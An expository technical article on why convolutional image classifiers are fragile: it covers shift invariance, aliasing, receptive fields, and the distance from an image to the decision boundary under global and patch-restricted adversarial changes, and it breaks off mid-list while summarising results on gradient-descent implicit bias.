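# Spatial Invariance and the Fragility of Convolutional Networks: Why Small Localized Changes Cross Their Decision Boundaries

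## Convolution, receptive fields and decision boundaries

A convolutional neural network (CNN) has layers that apply the same small filters at every position of an image. Its best-known use is classification, in which it assigns a photograph a label such as "dog". Applying the same filters everywhere does not guarantee that the network will recognize an object wherever it appears in the frame. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, showed that moving a photograph by one pixel can change the label. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, computed alterations that also change the label and are often too faint for a person to notice.

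CNNs are now used alongside vision transformers, which relate distant parts of an image to one another directly. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues, 2026) argues that CNNs still matter because they learn from fewer examples and their modernized versions compete well with transformers.

### From pixels to feature maps

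A computer represents an image as a list of numbers. A grey image has one brightness value per pixel and a colour image has three, so a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has 150,528 numbers, usually on a scale from 0 to 1. A fully connected layer multiplies the list by a matrix that has a separate weight for each pair of input and output, and nothing in that matrix reflects which pixels are neighbours.

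Convolution preserves the neighbourhoods in an image, since each output depends on a few adjacent inputs. It also applies the same weights at every location, which is called weight sharing. *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning* (Dumoulin and Visin, 2016) gives the example of a 3×3 filter that slides over a 4×4 image and produces four outputs. The matrix for this operation has 64 entries, each of which is either zero or one of the filter's nine weights.

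A row of eight pixels, dark except for a bright one in fourth place (0 0 0 1 0 0 0 0), can illustrate convolution with the filter (−1, 2, −1). At each position the filter doubles the central pixel and subtracts its two neighbours, so it responds to spots that stand out from their surroundings. It fits into the row in six places and yields 0, −1, 2, −1, 0, 0. Padding the row with a zero at each end brings the output back to eight values, 0, 0, −1, 2, −1, 0, 0, 0. Deep networks especially need padding because each layer without it trims the image. In an example from the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), ten layers of 5×5 filters without padding shrink a 240×240 image to 200×200, which removes 30% of the picture, all from the edges.

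Most networks then set negative values to zero, an operation called ReLU. This gives the feature map 0 0 0 2 0 0 0 0, which shows where the input matched the filter's pattern. A real layer has many filters and produces one such map for each.

Three further operations make the maps smaller:

- Stride, or subsampling, keeps only some positions. With a stride of 2 the filter moves in hops of two, which Dumoulin and Visin point out is the same as moving in single steps and discarding every other result. For input size i, filter size k, padding p and stride s, the output size is (i + 2p − k)/s, rounded down, plus 1. The eight-pixel row gives four values, from positions 1, 3, 5 and 7.
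- Pooling replaces each small window by its maximum or its average. Max pooling over adjacent pairs turns the feature map above into 0 2 0 0.
- Global average pooling takes a single average over the whole map, here 2/8 = 0.25.

*Network In Network* (2013) introduced global average pooling to replace the fully connected layers that used to end a CNN. Those layers attach a separate weight to each location, so they don't treat all positions alike, as the convolutions do. They also have many weights. When Alabau-Bosque and colleagues replaced them with global average pooling and one small layer in VGG-16, a much-studied CNN, the number of trainable weights fell from 5.2 million to about 82,000.

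### Equivariance and invariance

If the bright pixel moves one place to the right, the feature map becomes 0 0 0 0 2 0 0 0, which is the previous map shifted by one place. This is shift equivariance. The global average is still 0.25, which is shift invariance. Gabot, Lim and colleagues (2025) define both properties formally in *Shift-Equivariant Complex-Valued Convolutional Neural Networks*. If T shifts a signal by one place, a function f is equivariant when f(Tx) = T f(x) and invariant when f(Tx) = f(x). Their T is a circular shift, in which the pixel that leaves at one end re-enters at the other. Circular shifts suit proofs because no pixels are lost. In a realistic shift, such as when a camera turns, old pixels leave the frame and new ones enter.

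A sum or an average does not depend on the order of its terms, so global pooling turns any equivariant map into an invariant number. From this Azulay and Weiss derive a guarantee: a network with a stride of one throughout and global pooling at the end gives the same output for a pattern and for its shifted copy, even if the pattern resembles nothing in the training data. (With zero padding the guarantee needs a small proviso, since a pattern that touches the border meets zeros where it would otherwise meet pixels.)

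The guarantee fails with a stride of 2, which keeps only positions 1, 3, 5 and 7 of the feature map. The original row then gives 0 0 0 0, with an average of 0, while the shifted row gives 0 0 2 0, with an average of 0.5. Moving the spot by one pixel has raised the response to it from zero to full strength. Engineers call this kind of corruption aliasing.

Max pooling reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. A lone peak gives the same pooled value at position 3 as at position 4, because both positions lie in one window. But if two neighbouring positions are active, each with the value 2, the result depends on where they fall. At positions 3 and 4 they share a window, and the average of the pooled values is 0.5. At positions 4 and 5 they fall into separate windows, and the average is 1. Gabot and colleagues trace this to the structure of ordinary pooling, which applies a filter with a stride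 of one and then subsamples. For most networks in use, the usual textbook explanation of invariance is therefore only approximately true. That explanation, found for instance in *Machine Learning* (2025), is that CNNs are invariant because repeated pooling reduces the input to one vector without a spatial index.

### Why designers wanted invariance

The idea goes back to *Neocognitron* (Fukushima, 1980), which describes a network of the same name whose structure follows a model of the visual cortex. Fukushima's previous network, the cognitron, treated the same pattern at two positions as two different patterns. Most optical character readers of the period had a similar weakness because they needed each character in a standard position beforehand, which is hard to arrange when the input is noisy or distorted.

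The neocognitron arranges its cells in planes. All the cells in a plane have the same input connections, shifted in position from cell to cell, which is now called weight sharing. Each plane of feature detectors is followed by a plane of cells that tolerate shifts in position better. Each of these cells responds strongly if at least one detector in its neighbourhood does, which is similar to max pooling. The region of the input that affects a cell grows from stage to stage, until a single cell covers the entire input. Fukushima simulated the network on a 16×16 input with the digits 0 to 4, presenting each digit twenty times at random positions. Afterwards, each digit activated its own final cell regardless of position.

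That test was small, and with ten digits the network worked only when its parameters were carefully adjusted, which Fukushima attributed to having too few planes. The neocognitron also thinned out its cells with depth, so the step that disrupted the eight-pixel example was part of the design from the beginning.

### Theoretical and effective receptive fields

The receptive field of a unit is the region of the input image that can influence it. Stacking layers of small filters enlarges this region. *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (2021) gives the example of a unit behind three layers of 3×3 filters, which has a 7×7 receptive field. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2025), a paper on medical image reconstruction, gives the general rule r(before) = s · r(after) + (k − s), where k is the filter width and s is the stride. One starts with a single unit, whose size is 1, and applies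 the rule backwards through each layer. Three layers of 3×3 filters with a stride of 1 give widths of 3, 5 and then 7. If the middle layer has a stride of 2, the widths are 3, 7 and 9. Each further stride above 1 multiplies the reach of all the layers above it.

Deep networks accumulate very large receptive fields in this way. *PatchGuard* (Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2020) cites a field of 483×483 pixels for ResNet-50, a standard CNN, so every pixel in a 224×224 image can, in principle, affect every feature in the last map.

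In practice, the pixels in a unit's receptive field influence its output very unevenly. In *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) measured each pixel's influence by the derivative of the unit's output with respect to that pixel, and explained the unevenness by counting the paths from each pixel to the output. With three one-dimensional convolutional layers of width three and all weights equal to one, the seven pixels of the receptive field have 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3 and 1 paths to the output, so the central pixel has seven times the influence of an outermost one. As layers are added, this distribution approaches a Gaussian. Its width grows only with √n, where n is the number of layers, while the theoretical receptive field grows in proportion to n, so the share of the field with substantial influence shrinks as 1/√n.

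The derivation makes simplifying assumptions about the weights, and further assumptions when the network uses ReLU. Simulations by Luo and colleagues still came fairly close to the theory, with a growth exponent of 0.56 compared with the predicted 0.5. Training widens the effective field. In a network for labelling street scenes, with a theoretical field of 505×505, the effective field's diameter rose from about 100 pixels to about 150. In a classifier for 32×32 images, the theoretical field was 74×74, but the effective field did not fill the image even after training.

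Not all recent convolutional networks use small filters. *WBMM* (2026) lists a progression from 7×7 filters in ConvNeXt, a 2022 CNN, to 31×31, 51×51 and 101×101. *UniConvNet* (2025) combines 7×7, 9×9 and 11×11 filters to widen the effective receptive field.

### The decision boundary and the distance to it

The last layer of a classifier produces one score per class, called a logit, and the class with the highest logit becomes the label. For two classes i and j, let F(x) be the logit of i minus the logit of j for an image x. Class i has the higher logit when F(x) is positive, and class j has the higher logit when it is negative. The decision boundary between them is the set of images with F(x) = 0. If there are more than two classes, crossing this boundary changes the label only where no third class has a higher logit.

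How far is a given image from the boundary? If F is linear, F(x) = w·x + b, the answer is exact: |F(x)| divided by the length of w. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues start from this case, in which the shortest way out is a straight line at right angles to the boundary. For a real network one replaces w by the gradient ∇F(x), the list of rates at which F changes as each pixel value changes. The first-order boundary distance is then

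|F(x)| / ‖∇F(x)‖.

An image is thus close to the boundary if the two scores are nearly equal, or if F is steep.

Suppose an image has two pixels, with values 0.8 and 0.9, and F(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 4. Then F = 2.4 + 3.6 − 4 = 2. The gradient is (3, 4), its length is 5, and the distance to the boundary is 2/5 = 0.4. The shortest change that reaches the boundary is (−0.24, −0.32), which takes the image to (0.56, 0.58), where F = 0.

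The size of that change depends on the norm, the rule for measuring it. Four are in common use. (L0 is a count and does not strictly qualify as a norm, but the name has stuck.)

| Norm | What it measures | Size of (−0.24, −0.32) | Smallest change that reaches the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of changed values | 2 | 1 |
| L1 | total change | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| L2 | Euclidean length | 0.40 | 0.40 |
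| L-infinity | largest single change | 0.32 | about 0.29 |

The last column shows that the smallest change that reaches the boundary is different under each norm. Under L1, it lowers only the more influential pixel, from 0.9 to 0.4. Under L-infinity, it darkens both pixels equally, by 2/7. *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* (Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues, 2018) gives the general rule that the numerator stays |F| and the denominator is the dual norm of the gradient. The dual norm is L-infinity for L1 distances, L2 for L2 distances, and L1 for L-infinity distances.

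Elsayed and colleagues define the "margin" as the smallest distance from any training image to the decision boundary. The word also means the whole gap between two classes, measured along the direction that separates them. When the boundary is midway between the classes, each class is half that gap away from it.

When F is curved, the formula only estimates the distance. If F(x) = x² − 1 and x = 3, it gives 8/6, or 1.33, while the true distance to the boundary at x = 1 is 2. DeepFool, the search procedure of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, therefore takes the step, recomputes the gradient and steps again. Here the second step brings the total to 1.87. In many dimensions the path can bend and end at a boundary point that is not the nearest. A shortest perturbation must meet the boundary at a right angle, and *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) shows that those DeepFool finds often do not. Computing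 exact distances is infeasible for deep networks, so most published figures from such searches are upper bounds.

### Adversarial perturbations and three kinds of small change

An adversarial perturbation is a small change chosen to make a classifier err. In *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) distinguish between searching for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary and searching for the most damaging change within a fixed maximum size. Random noise is a much weaker test because the boundary is far away in most random directions, even though almost every image has a boundary nearby in some direction.

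Adversarial training defends against such perturbations by training the network on them. At each step, an attack alters the training images to do as much harm as it can within a fixed size limit, and the network learns from the altered images. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues count this among the most effective defences, but say it can take up to fifty times as much computation as ordinary training. Resistance to changes that are small in one norm also need not carry over to changes that are small in another.

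Research on CNNs considers three kinds of small change: a shift of the whole image, a change confined to a few pixels or one patch, and a faint change spread over all pixels. The norms rank these very differently. Altering all 150,528 values of a colour image by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, produces a change with an L2 length of about 1.5. Turning a single pixel from black to white produces a similar L2 length, about 1.7, but the largest change to any one value is 255 times greater.

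A shift may not be small in any norm. When the spot in the eight-pixel row moved by one place, two values changed by the full range from dark to bright. A large distance to the decision boundary therefore does not protect against shifts, and complete shift invariance does not by itself determine how near the boundary is in other directions.

Shifts test whether a network is invariant enough, and they need no adversary. Azulay and Weiss applied a fixed one-pixel displacement and did not search for one that would fool the network. Sparse, patch and faint changes test whether invariance makes a network less robust to adversarial attack, and *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (Singla, Ge and colleagues, 2021) argues that it does. A successful attack on one CNN cannot establish this, because networks of other designs have adversarial perturbations too. Testing it requires comparing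 networks that differ in how invariant they are and in as little else as possible. The same network can be too sensitive to shifts and also less robust because of the invariance it does have. If so, making its predictions more stable under shifts could bring its decision boundaries closer to the images.

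## Theory: what shift invariance does to the margin

The mathematical argument that shift invariance reduces robustness starts with linear classifiers, which label an image by a weighted sum of its pixels. Singla and colleagues prove that a linear classifier that gives all circular shifts of an image the same label can separate two classes only by their average brightness. Classes that differ clearly in shape but little in average brightness then lie close to the decision boundary.

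### Why only the mean remains

The DC component of an image x with d pixels (the name comes from direct current in electrical engineering) is the sum of its pixel values divided by √d:

DC(x) = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_d)/√d.

This is the mean brightness multiplied by √d. A circular shift only reorders the pixels, so it leaves the DC component unchanged.

Theorem 1 concerns two classes of training images together with all their circular shifts. A linear classifier can separate the classes if and only if every DC component in one class lies below every DC component in the other. The largest possible margin is the gap between the closest DC components of the two classes, and the classifier that achieves it gives every pixel the same weight, 1/√d.

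The proof works by averaging. Over the d circular shifts of an image x, each pixel value visits each position exactly once. The average of the shifted images is therefore a uniform image in which every pixel equals the mean of x. For any weight vector w, this gives

average of w·x over all shifts = DC(w) × DC(x).

Suppose that w separates the classes. Every shift of an image a from one class then scores below some threshold T, and every shift of an image b from the other class scores above it. Their average scores must lie on the same sides, so DC(w) × DC(a) < T < DC(w) × DC(b). If DC(w) is positive, DC(a) must be smaller than DC(b), and this holds for every such pair. (If DC(w) is negative, the order reverses.)

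To find the largest margin, let w have length 1. The lowest score among the shifts of b is at most their average score, and the highest score among the shifts of a is at least their average score. The gap between these two scores is therefore at most DC(w) × (DC(b) − DC(a)). DC(w) is largest, at 1, when all the weights are equal. Equal weights also give every shift of an image the same score, so the gap reaches its upper limit, DC(b) − DC(a).

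For example, in a four-pixel image with a grey background of 0, (1, 0, 0, 0) is a white dot and (−1, 0, 0, 0) is a black dot. The weights (1, 0, 0, 0) give them scores of 1 and −1, but the other three shifts of each dot all score 0, so there is no gap between the classes when all shifts are included. Equal weights of ½ give every white dot a score of ½ and every black dot a score of −½, so the margin is 1.

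Chen and Zhu (2023), in *On the Implicit Bias of Linear Equivariant Steerable Networks*, prove a more general version for any finite group of transformations. A linear network that is invariant to the group gives the same output for an image as for the average of all the image's transformed copies. The information this averaging removes depends on the transformations. Averaging the four quarter-turns of a square greyscale image leaves about a quarter of its pixel values independent, while averaging all its circular shifts leaves only its mean. For a colour image, averaging the shifts leaves three values, the means of the red, green and blue channels.

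### A white dot against a black dot

Singla and colleagues apply the theorem to two classes with one image each, a white dot and a black dot on a grey background of d pixels. Their DC components are 1/√d and −1/√d. Without shifts, the largest margin is 2, the distance between the two images. Including all circular shifts reduces it to 2/√d.

For a 28×28 image, d is 784 and √d is 28, so each dot lies 1/28 from the boundary instead of 1. The shortest change that reaches the boundary lowers every pixel by 1/784 of the dot's height, which leaves the dot plainly visible. For square images √d is the side length, so doubling the side halves the distance. At 224×224 the distance is 1/224.

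Singla and colleagues do not work out what this means for a localized change, but it follows directly. The shift-invariant boundary is the set of images whose pixels sum to 0, and the white-dot image has a sum of 1, so lowering any single pixel by slightly more than 1 flips the label. The unconstrained classifier puts all its weight on the dot's own position, so only a change to that pixel can flip its label, and the pixel must also be lowered by slightly more than 1. Invariance therefore leaves the size of the necessary one-pixel change the same but raises the number of pixels where it works from one to 784.

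(If −1 is the darkest value an image can hold, a background pixel can only bring the sum to exactly 0, and a second pixel has to darken slightly to complete the crossing.)

When the change is spread evenly over a 5×5 patch, each pixel needs to fall by just over 1/25, so the change has an L2 length of about 0.2. The patch can be anywhere in the image.

### Infinitely wide networks

Operations such as ReLU make a CNN a nonlinear classifier, but Theorem 2 gives a case in which a network with ReLU has the same boundary as the linear classifier. The theorem assumes that the network is infinitely wide, with no limit on the number of units or filters in a layer. Under suitable conditions, training such a network by gradient descent on squared error is equivalent to kernel regression. Kernel regression predicts a new image's label from a weighted sum of its similarities to the training images, using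 a formula called a kernel to measure similarity. The network's kernel, called the neural tangent kernel, depends only on the network's architecture and the distribution of its initial weights.

The training set in the theorem has two images, x with label +1 and its negative −x with label −1. By symmetry they receive opposite weights, so the prediction for a new image z is proportional to k(z, x) − k(z, −x). For a fully connected network with two layers and no bias terms (constants added before the ReLU), the kernel is

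k(z, x) = [2 z·x (π − φ) + ‖z‖ ‖x‖ sin φ]/π,

where φ is the angle between z and x. Replacing x by −x turns φ into π − φ and reverses the sign of z·x. The sine terms cancel, and the remainder is 2 z·x. After scaling, the prediction is z·x divided by x·x, which is linear. For the two dots, this is the value of the one pixel where the dot was.

The convolutional version applies filters of width q with circular padding, then ReLU, then global average pooling. Its kernel compares every patch of z with every patch of x and averages the results. The same cancellation takes place for each pair of patches and leaves twice their dot product. Summed over all pairs, these products depend only on the sum of the pixels in z and the sum of the pixels in x. The scaled prediction is

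(sum of the pixels in z)/(sum of the pixels in x).

The boundary does not depend on the filter width. It is again the set of images whose pixels sum to 0, so the margin between the two opposite images is the difference between their DC components.

These steps depend heavily on the theorem's assumptions, which include infinite width, two opposite training images x and −x, two layers and no bias terms. The matrix of similarities between the training images must also be invertible. It is not invertible if the pixels of x sum to 0, because x and −x are then equally similar to every image and the kernel cannot separate them. Finite networks of this design have the same defect. Because ReLU(a) − ReLU(−a) = a, their pooled features for x and −x can differ only by multiples of the sum of x's pixels. Bias terms or additional layers generally break this relation, but Theorem 2 does not cover networks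 that have them.

Singla and colleagues tested the prediction outside the infinite-width limit by training finite networks on the two dots and searching for the smallest L2 change that flipped the label. The average size of this change was close to 1 for a fully connected network and about 1/√d for a shift-invariant CNN. The altered images for the CNN looked the same as the originals, while those for the fully connected network looked plain grey because the attack had to erase the dot.

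### Classes that differ in more than brightness

Photographs of cats and dogs overlap in mean brightness, so by Theorem 1 no linear classifier can label all their shifts correctly, and there is no margin to measure. CNNs do separate such classes, so they must use nonlinear features, and the theorem does not describe their decision boundaries.

Some useful nonlinear features are invariant to shifts. *Group-invariant max filtering* (Cahill, Iverson and colleagues, 2022) studies features that compare a template with every shifted version of an image and keep the best match. Convolution followed by max pooling over the whole image does this. The power spectrum, which records the strength of each spatial frequency, is another special case. It is invariant because a shift moves the crests of the waves that make up an image but does not change their height.

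Cahill and colleagues prove that 2d generic templates, where d is the number of pixels, are enough to give different outputs for any two images that are not shifts of each other. For a 28×28 image, that is 1,568 templates. They also prove that the response to a template of length 1 never changes by more than the L2 length of the change to the image. Shift-invariant features can therefore retain everything except position without any single feature being oversensitive.

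The power spectrum cannot distinguish the two dots, because a white dot and a black dot have the same strength at every frequency. The largest and smallest pixel values do distinguish them, and both come from templates with a single non-zero pixel. An illustrative rule labels an image "white dot" if its largest and smallest pixel values add up to more than 0. For the white-dot image, the sum is 1 + 0 = 1. The smallest change that reaches the boundary lowers the dot and one background pixel by ½ each. This change has a length of 1/√2, or about 0.71, whatever the size of the image.

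No shift-invariant classifier can keep both classes more than 0.71 from its boundary. A white dot at one position and a black dot at another are √2 apart. A classifier that labels both correctly must have a boundary somewhere on the line between them, so at least one of the images lies within 0.71 of it. In this example, shift invariance therefore makes a fall in the margin from 1 to 0.71 unavoidable. The rest of the fall, to 1/28, comes from relying on the mean.

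| Rule for "white dot" (28×28 image) | Boundary distance, dot in its training position | Boundary distance, dot moved | Positions where lowering one pixel by just over 1 flips the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel at the training position is above 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum of all pixels is above 0 | 1/28 | 1/28 | 784 |
| Largest plus smallest pixel is above 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 784 |

The better rule removes most of the weakness to faint, widespread changes but is still vulnerable to a single-pixel change at any position. Some of this vulnerability is unavoidable. An image with both a white dot and a black dot differs by one pixel from an image with either dot alone. Whichever label a shift-invariant classifier gives the two-dot image, a one-pixel change has flipped the label of one of the single-dot images. Whether that counts as an error is debatable, since the altered image contains both dots.

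Tsoukanis (2026), in *Distortion of Random Max Filters over Reflection Groups*, partly answers whether a ReLU network can learn features as stable as these. The result uses orbit distance, which is the distance between two images after the best possible alignment. For a white dot and a black dot under circular shifts, it is √2. If a ReLU network without bias terms is exactly invariant and gives different outputs to any two images that are not transformed copies of each other, then the distance between its outputs is between a and b times the orbit distance, for some positive constants a and b. The lower bound means that the network cannot map two images arbitrarily close together relative to their orbit distance.

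The general proof puts no limit on the ratio b/a, so it may still be large. Tsoukanis calculates it for many random templates under groups generated by reflections. It grows as √d for sign flips of individual values and as d^(3/2) for arbitrary reorderings. Circular shifts do not form a reflection group in images of more than two pixels, so these rates do not apply to them. The growth also comes from choosing templates at random. For reflection groups, a suitable set of d templates followed by a linear map reduces the ratio to 1.

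The two-layer network of Theorem 2 falls outside this guarantee, because its features merge x with −x whenever the pixels sum to 0. Tsoukanis also cites an earlier result that sum pooling after ReLU lacks the lower bound in expectation over random parameters. In theory, then, a shift-invariant network can have a wide margin, but these results don't guarantee that training will find one. It can happen, at least with artificial data. In a synthetic test by Singla and colleagues, the CNN was more robust than the fully connected network when the classes were made of different frequencies.

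### Robustness when objects move

The unconstrained classifier has a boundary distance of 1 only when the dot is in its training position. If the dot moves by one pixel, the score falls to 0 and the image is on the boundary. Chen and Zhu prove a general version of this result for linear networks. They compare an invariant network with a fully connected one trained on the same images, assuming that an invariant classifier can separate the classes and that the transformations preserve length, as circular shifts do. Across all the transformed copies, the invariant network's smallest distance to the boundary is at least as large as the fully connected network's. In the dot example, the smallest distance is 1/28 for the invariant classifier and 0 for the unconstrained one.

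Chen and Zhu also show that training the fully connected network on all the transformed copies leads to the same classifier as building in the invariance. In the linear case, then, the margin shrinks because all shifts must receive the same label, whether the architecture or the training data imposes that requirement.

In return, invariance can give a tighter bound on the error on new images. Chen and Zhu bound this error by a term that shrinks as the number n of training examples grows. If white and black dots appear equally often at every position in a 28×28 image, the term is 2/√n for the invariant network and 56/√n for the fully connected one. These are upper limits on the error, but they suggest why invariance is attractive when data are scarce.

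*Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* (Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann, 2023) argues that the definition of robustness should reflect the symmetry of the task. If the correct label does not depend on position, the paper measures a perturbation by the difference that remains after aligning the original and perturbed images as closely as possible. An attacker may then make a small change and also shift the image by any amount. A classifier with the same invariance as the task needs only ordinary robustness to withstand both. By this standard, the unconstrained dot classifier has no robustness, and the mean-based classifier is more robust.

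Which measure to use depends on the application. The unconstrained classifier's extra distance gives real protection if every image is centred, but not if objects can appear anywhere. Schuchardt and colleagues make a similar point about rotation, which is harmless when the task is to outline cell nuclei but turns a handwritten 6 into a 9.

### The same scaling without invariance

Networks that are not shift invariant can also have a boundary distance that shrinks as 1/√d, so this rate alone is not evidence of shift invariance. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026) studies CNNs with random weights that end in a fully connected layer, so their output depends on position. With probability at least 95%, a single gradient step of bounded length changes the label. The length of a typical image grows as √d, so the step shrinks as 1/√d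 relative to the image. Random fully connected networks have adversarial perturbations of the same order.

The proof follows the first-order distance formula, |F(x)|/‖∇F(x)‖. As the input grows, the score stays bounded and the gradient stays above a fixed size, so their ratio stays bounded. The result applies to untrained networks of fixed depth with smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU. The relative scaling also requires most pixel values to be well away from 0, so it does not cover the dots. Even so, the result weakens any inference from the scaling alone.

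Wang, Uddin and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness*, conclude that building more symmetry into a CNN makes it more robust, which appears to contradict Singla and colleagues. They add layers that are equivariant to rotation and changes of scale. Their main theorem, which covers transformations that preserve length, shows that the gradient of the gap between two class scores has the same size for an image and its transformed copies. The first-order distance to the boundary is therefore the same across those copies when the score gap is also the same, but it need not be large. For example, the mean-based dot classifier has the same gradient everywhere, yet its boundary is only 1/28 away.

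Their experiments gave mixed results. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a fully equivariant ten-layer network kept 65% accuracy against perturbations of size 0.01 from PGD, an attack that takes repeated gradient steps within a size limit. The accuracy of two other designs with equivariant layers fell almost to zero under larger PGD perturbations. On images already corrupted by noise, blur or similar effects, an ordinary CNN averaged 7.3% accuracy under perturbations of size 0.01. Adding a rotation-equivariant branch raised this to 13.6%, but adding a scale-equivariant branch as well lowered it to 3.0%. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of shift invariance, because the ordinary CNN already applies its filters at every position.

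## Theory: restricted changes, local filters and input size

Under the mean-based rule of the previous section, a white dot in a 28×28 image is 1/28 from the decision boundary if every pixel can change, but a distance of 1 away if only one pixel can. An attacker who controls a pixel or a patch generally needs a larger change than one who controls the whole image. The difference depends on how much of the network's sensitivity lies in the region the attacker controls.

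### When only some pixels may change

Let S be the set of values that an attacker may alter, and let r be the change, which is zero outside S. If the boundary is locally flat, r moves the score gap from F(x) to F(x) + ∇F(x)·r. Only the gradient entries inside S contribute to this product; call them g_S. For a given length of r, the product is largest when r points along g_S, and its size is then ‖g_S‖ ‖r‖. To close the gap it must equal |F(x)|, so the restricted boundary distance is

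|F(x)| / ‖g_S‖.

Dividing this by the unrestricted distance, |F(x)|/‖∇F(x)‖, gives the cost of the restriction:

‖∇F(x)‖ / ‖g_S‖ = 1/√p,

where p is the share of the squared gradient that lies inside S. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, derive this ratio for linear classifiers and any subspace of allowed changes, of which a set of pixels is a special case.

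The two-pixel image from the first section had a gradient of (3, 4), a score gap of 2 and a boundary distance of 0.4. If only the second pixel may change, p is 16/25 and the distance grows by a factor of 1.25, to 0.5. If only the first may change, p is 9/25 and the distance is 0.67. When only one value may change, the one with the largest gradient entry always needs the smallest change.

A CIFAR-10 image has 32×32 pixels with three colour values each, 3,072 in total, and a 4×4 patch covers 48 of them. If all gradient entries are equally large, the patch holds 48/3,072 = 1/64 of the squared gradient, so the distance is 8 times the unrestricted distance. If the patch holds a quarter of the squared gradient, the distance is only twice the unrestricted distance. The table gives more cases with equally large gradient entries, and the change to each value when the unrestricted distance is 0.2,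 an illustrative figure.

| Where the change may go | Values | Distance relative to an unrestricted change | Change to each value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere | 3,072 | 1 | 0.0036 |
| One 4×4 patch | 48 | 8 | 0.23 |
| One pixel, all three colours | 3 | 32 | 3.7 |
| One colour value | 1 | 55 | 11 |

The unrestricted change moves each value by about one step of an ordinary image file (1/255, or 0.0039). The patch needs a visible change. The changes in the last two rows are impossible, because values run only from 0 to 1. Changing one colour value would be enough only if that value accounted for at least 4% of the squared gradient, 123 times its equal share, and had room to move in the right direction.

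An attacker who can choose where to put the patch never needs a larger change than in the equal-gradient case, which takes eight times the unrestricted change. This is because the image divides into 64 separate 4×4 patches whose shares of the squared gradient add up to 1, so at least one patch holds 1/64 or more. The bound assumes that the flat approximation holds and that no value runs out of range.

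Patch attacks usually limit the range of each value but not the length of the change. Whether a patch can cross the decision boundary then depends on the largest shift in score it can produce. To calculate this shift, multiply the absolute value of each gradient entry in the patch by the distance the corresponding value can still move, then add the results. In the example above, a mid-grey patch with all its values at 0.5 can shift the score by about twice the amount needed to cross the boundary.

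Shift invariance determines how the gradient moves, but not how concentrated it is. If F(Tx) = F(x) for every circular shift T, then ∇F(Tx) = T∇F(x), so the gradient and any weak spots shift with the image. For example, a patch on a dog's ear that holds a quarter of the squared gradient still holds a quarter when the dog and the patch move together. The mean-based dot rule and the rule that adds the largest and smallest pixel values are both shift-invariant, but the first is equally sensitive to all pixels, while the second responds to only two at a time.

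The formula is less reliable for small regions than for large ones. A change restricted to a small region must be longer to reach the decision boundary, so it ends farther from the image, where the gradient may be quite different. The true distance can then be shorter or longer than the estimate.

### Random subspaces

Fawzi and colleagues restrict the attacker to combinations of m random directions in the space of images. For an image with d values, the subspace spanned by these directions contains about m/d of the squared length of any fixed vector, so the share p is about m/d. Within this subspace, the distance to a flat boundary is therefore about √(d/m) times the unrestricted distance.

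With m = 48 and d = 3,072, the law gives a factor of 8. For a boundary between two classes, the theorem puts the factor between 6.3 and 11.1 with at least 90% probability. This range narrows as m grows. For a single random direction, the law gives a factor of √d, but the bounds are much looser.

Because of the square root, an attacker restricted to a random 1% of the dimensions needs a change only ten times as long, which may still be too faint to see in a large photograph.

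For a curved boundary, the law needs a limit on curvature. Fawzi and colleagues measure curvature by the size of the balls that fit against the boundary from both sides, which is larger when the boundary is flatter. In the example with 48 random dimensions, their condition requires balls with a radius about 620 times the boundary distance.

That is a demanding condition, but the law's predictions were close to the distances measured on trained networks. Fawzi and colleagues tested two small LeNet-type CNNs and two larger VGG-type ones, using 1,000 images for each network. For subspaces containing from 1/100 to all of the dimensions, the average measured distance was 1.00 to 1.10 times the prediction. For LeNet on CIFAR-10, with d/m = 64, it was 1.06 times the prediction.

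These tests don't establish how large a change confined to a patch must be to cross the decision boundary. A random direction alters pixels all over the image, while a patch is a specific set of neighbouring pixels, and the patch's share of the gradient can be anything from 0 to 1. The law still gives a baseline, because if the change needed within a patch is less than √(d/m) times the smallest unrestricted change that crosses the boundary, the network is more sensitive to changes in that patch than to changes in a random subspace of the same dimension.

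Fawzi and colleagues also tried a subspace that was not fully random, spanned by shifted and rescaled copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016". It had about 1/228 of the image's dimensions. A combination of these words, too faint to see, changed the label of a photograph to "pineapple". A small change can therefore cross the boundary even when the allowed changes have a clear structure, although here the words could appear anywhere in the image.

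### Weight sharing and spatial frequency

Weight sharing may also affect which kinds of pattern a network is sensitive to. Any image is a sum of waves, and the Fourier transform lists the strength of each wave. Low spatial frequencies describe broad changes in brightness, and high ones describe fine detail. The Fourier transform of a linear classifier's weights gives the classifier's sensitivity to each frequency.

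*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Linear Convolutional Networks* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) studies networks without ReLU. In its convolutional network, the first L − 1 of L layers are circular convolutions with filters as wide as the input, and the last is fully connected. Both this network and a fully connected linear network compute a weighted sum β·x of the input values and can represent any choice of the weights β, so any difference between them after training comes from how gradient descent reaches a solution.

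The training data have two linearly separable classes, so many weight vectors label every example correctly. Gunasekar and colleagues proved that the two architectures settle on different ones:

- The fully connected network converges to the classifier with the largest L2 margin, whatever its depth.
- The convolutional network with two layers converges to the classifier with the smallest L1 norm of the Fourier transform of β, among those that give every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side.
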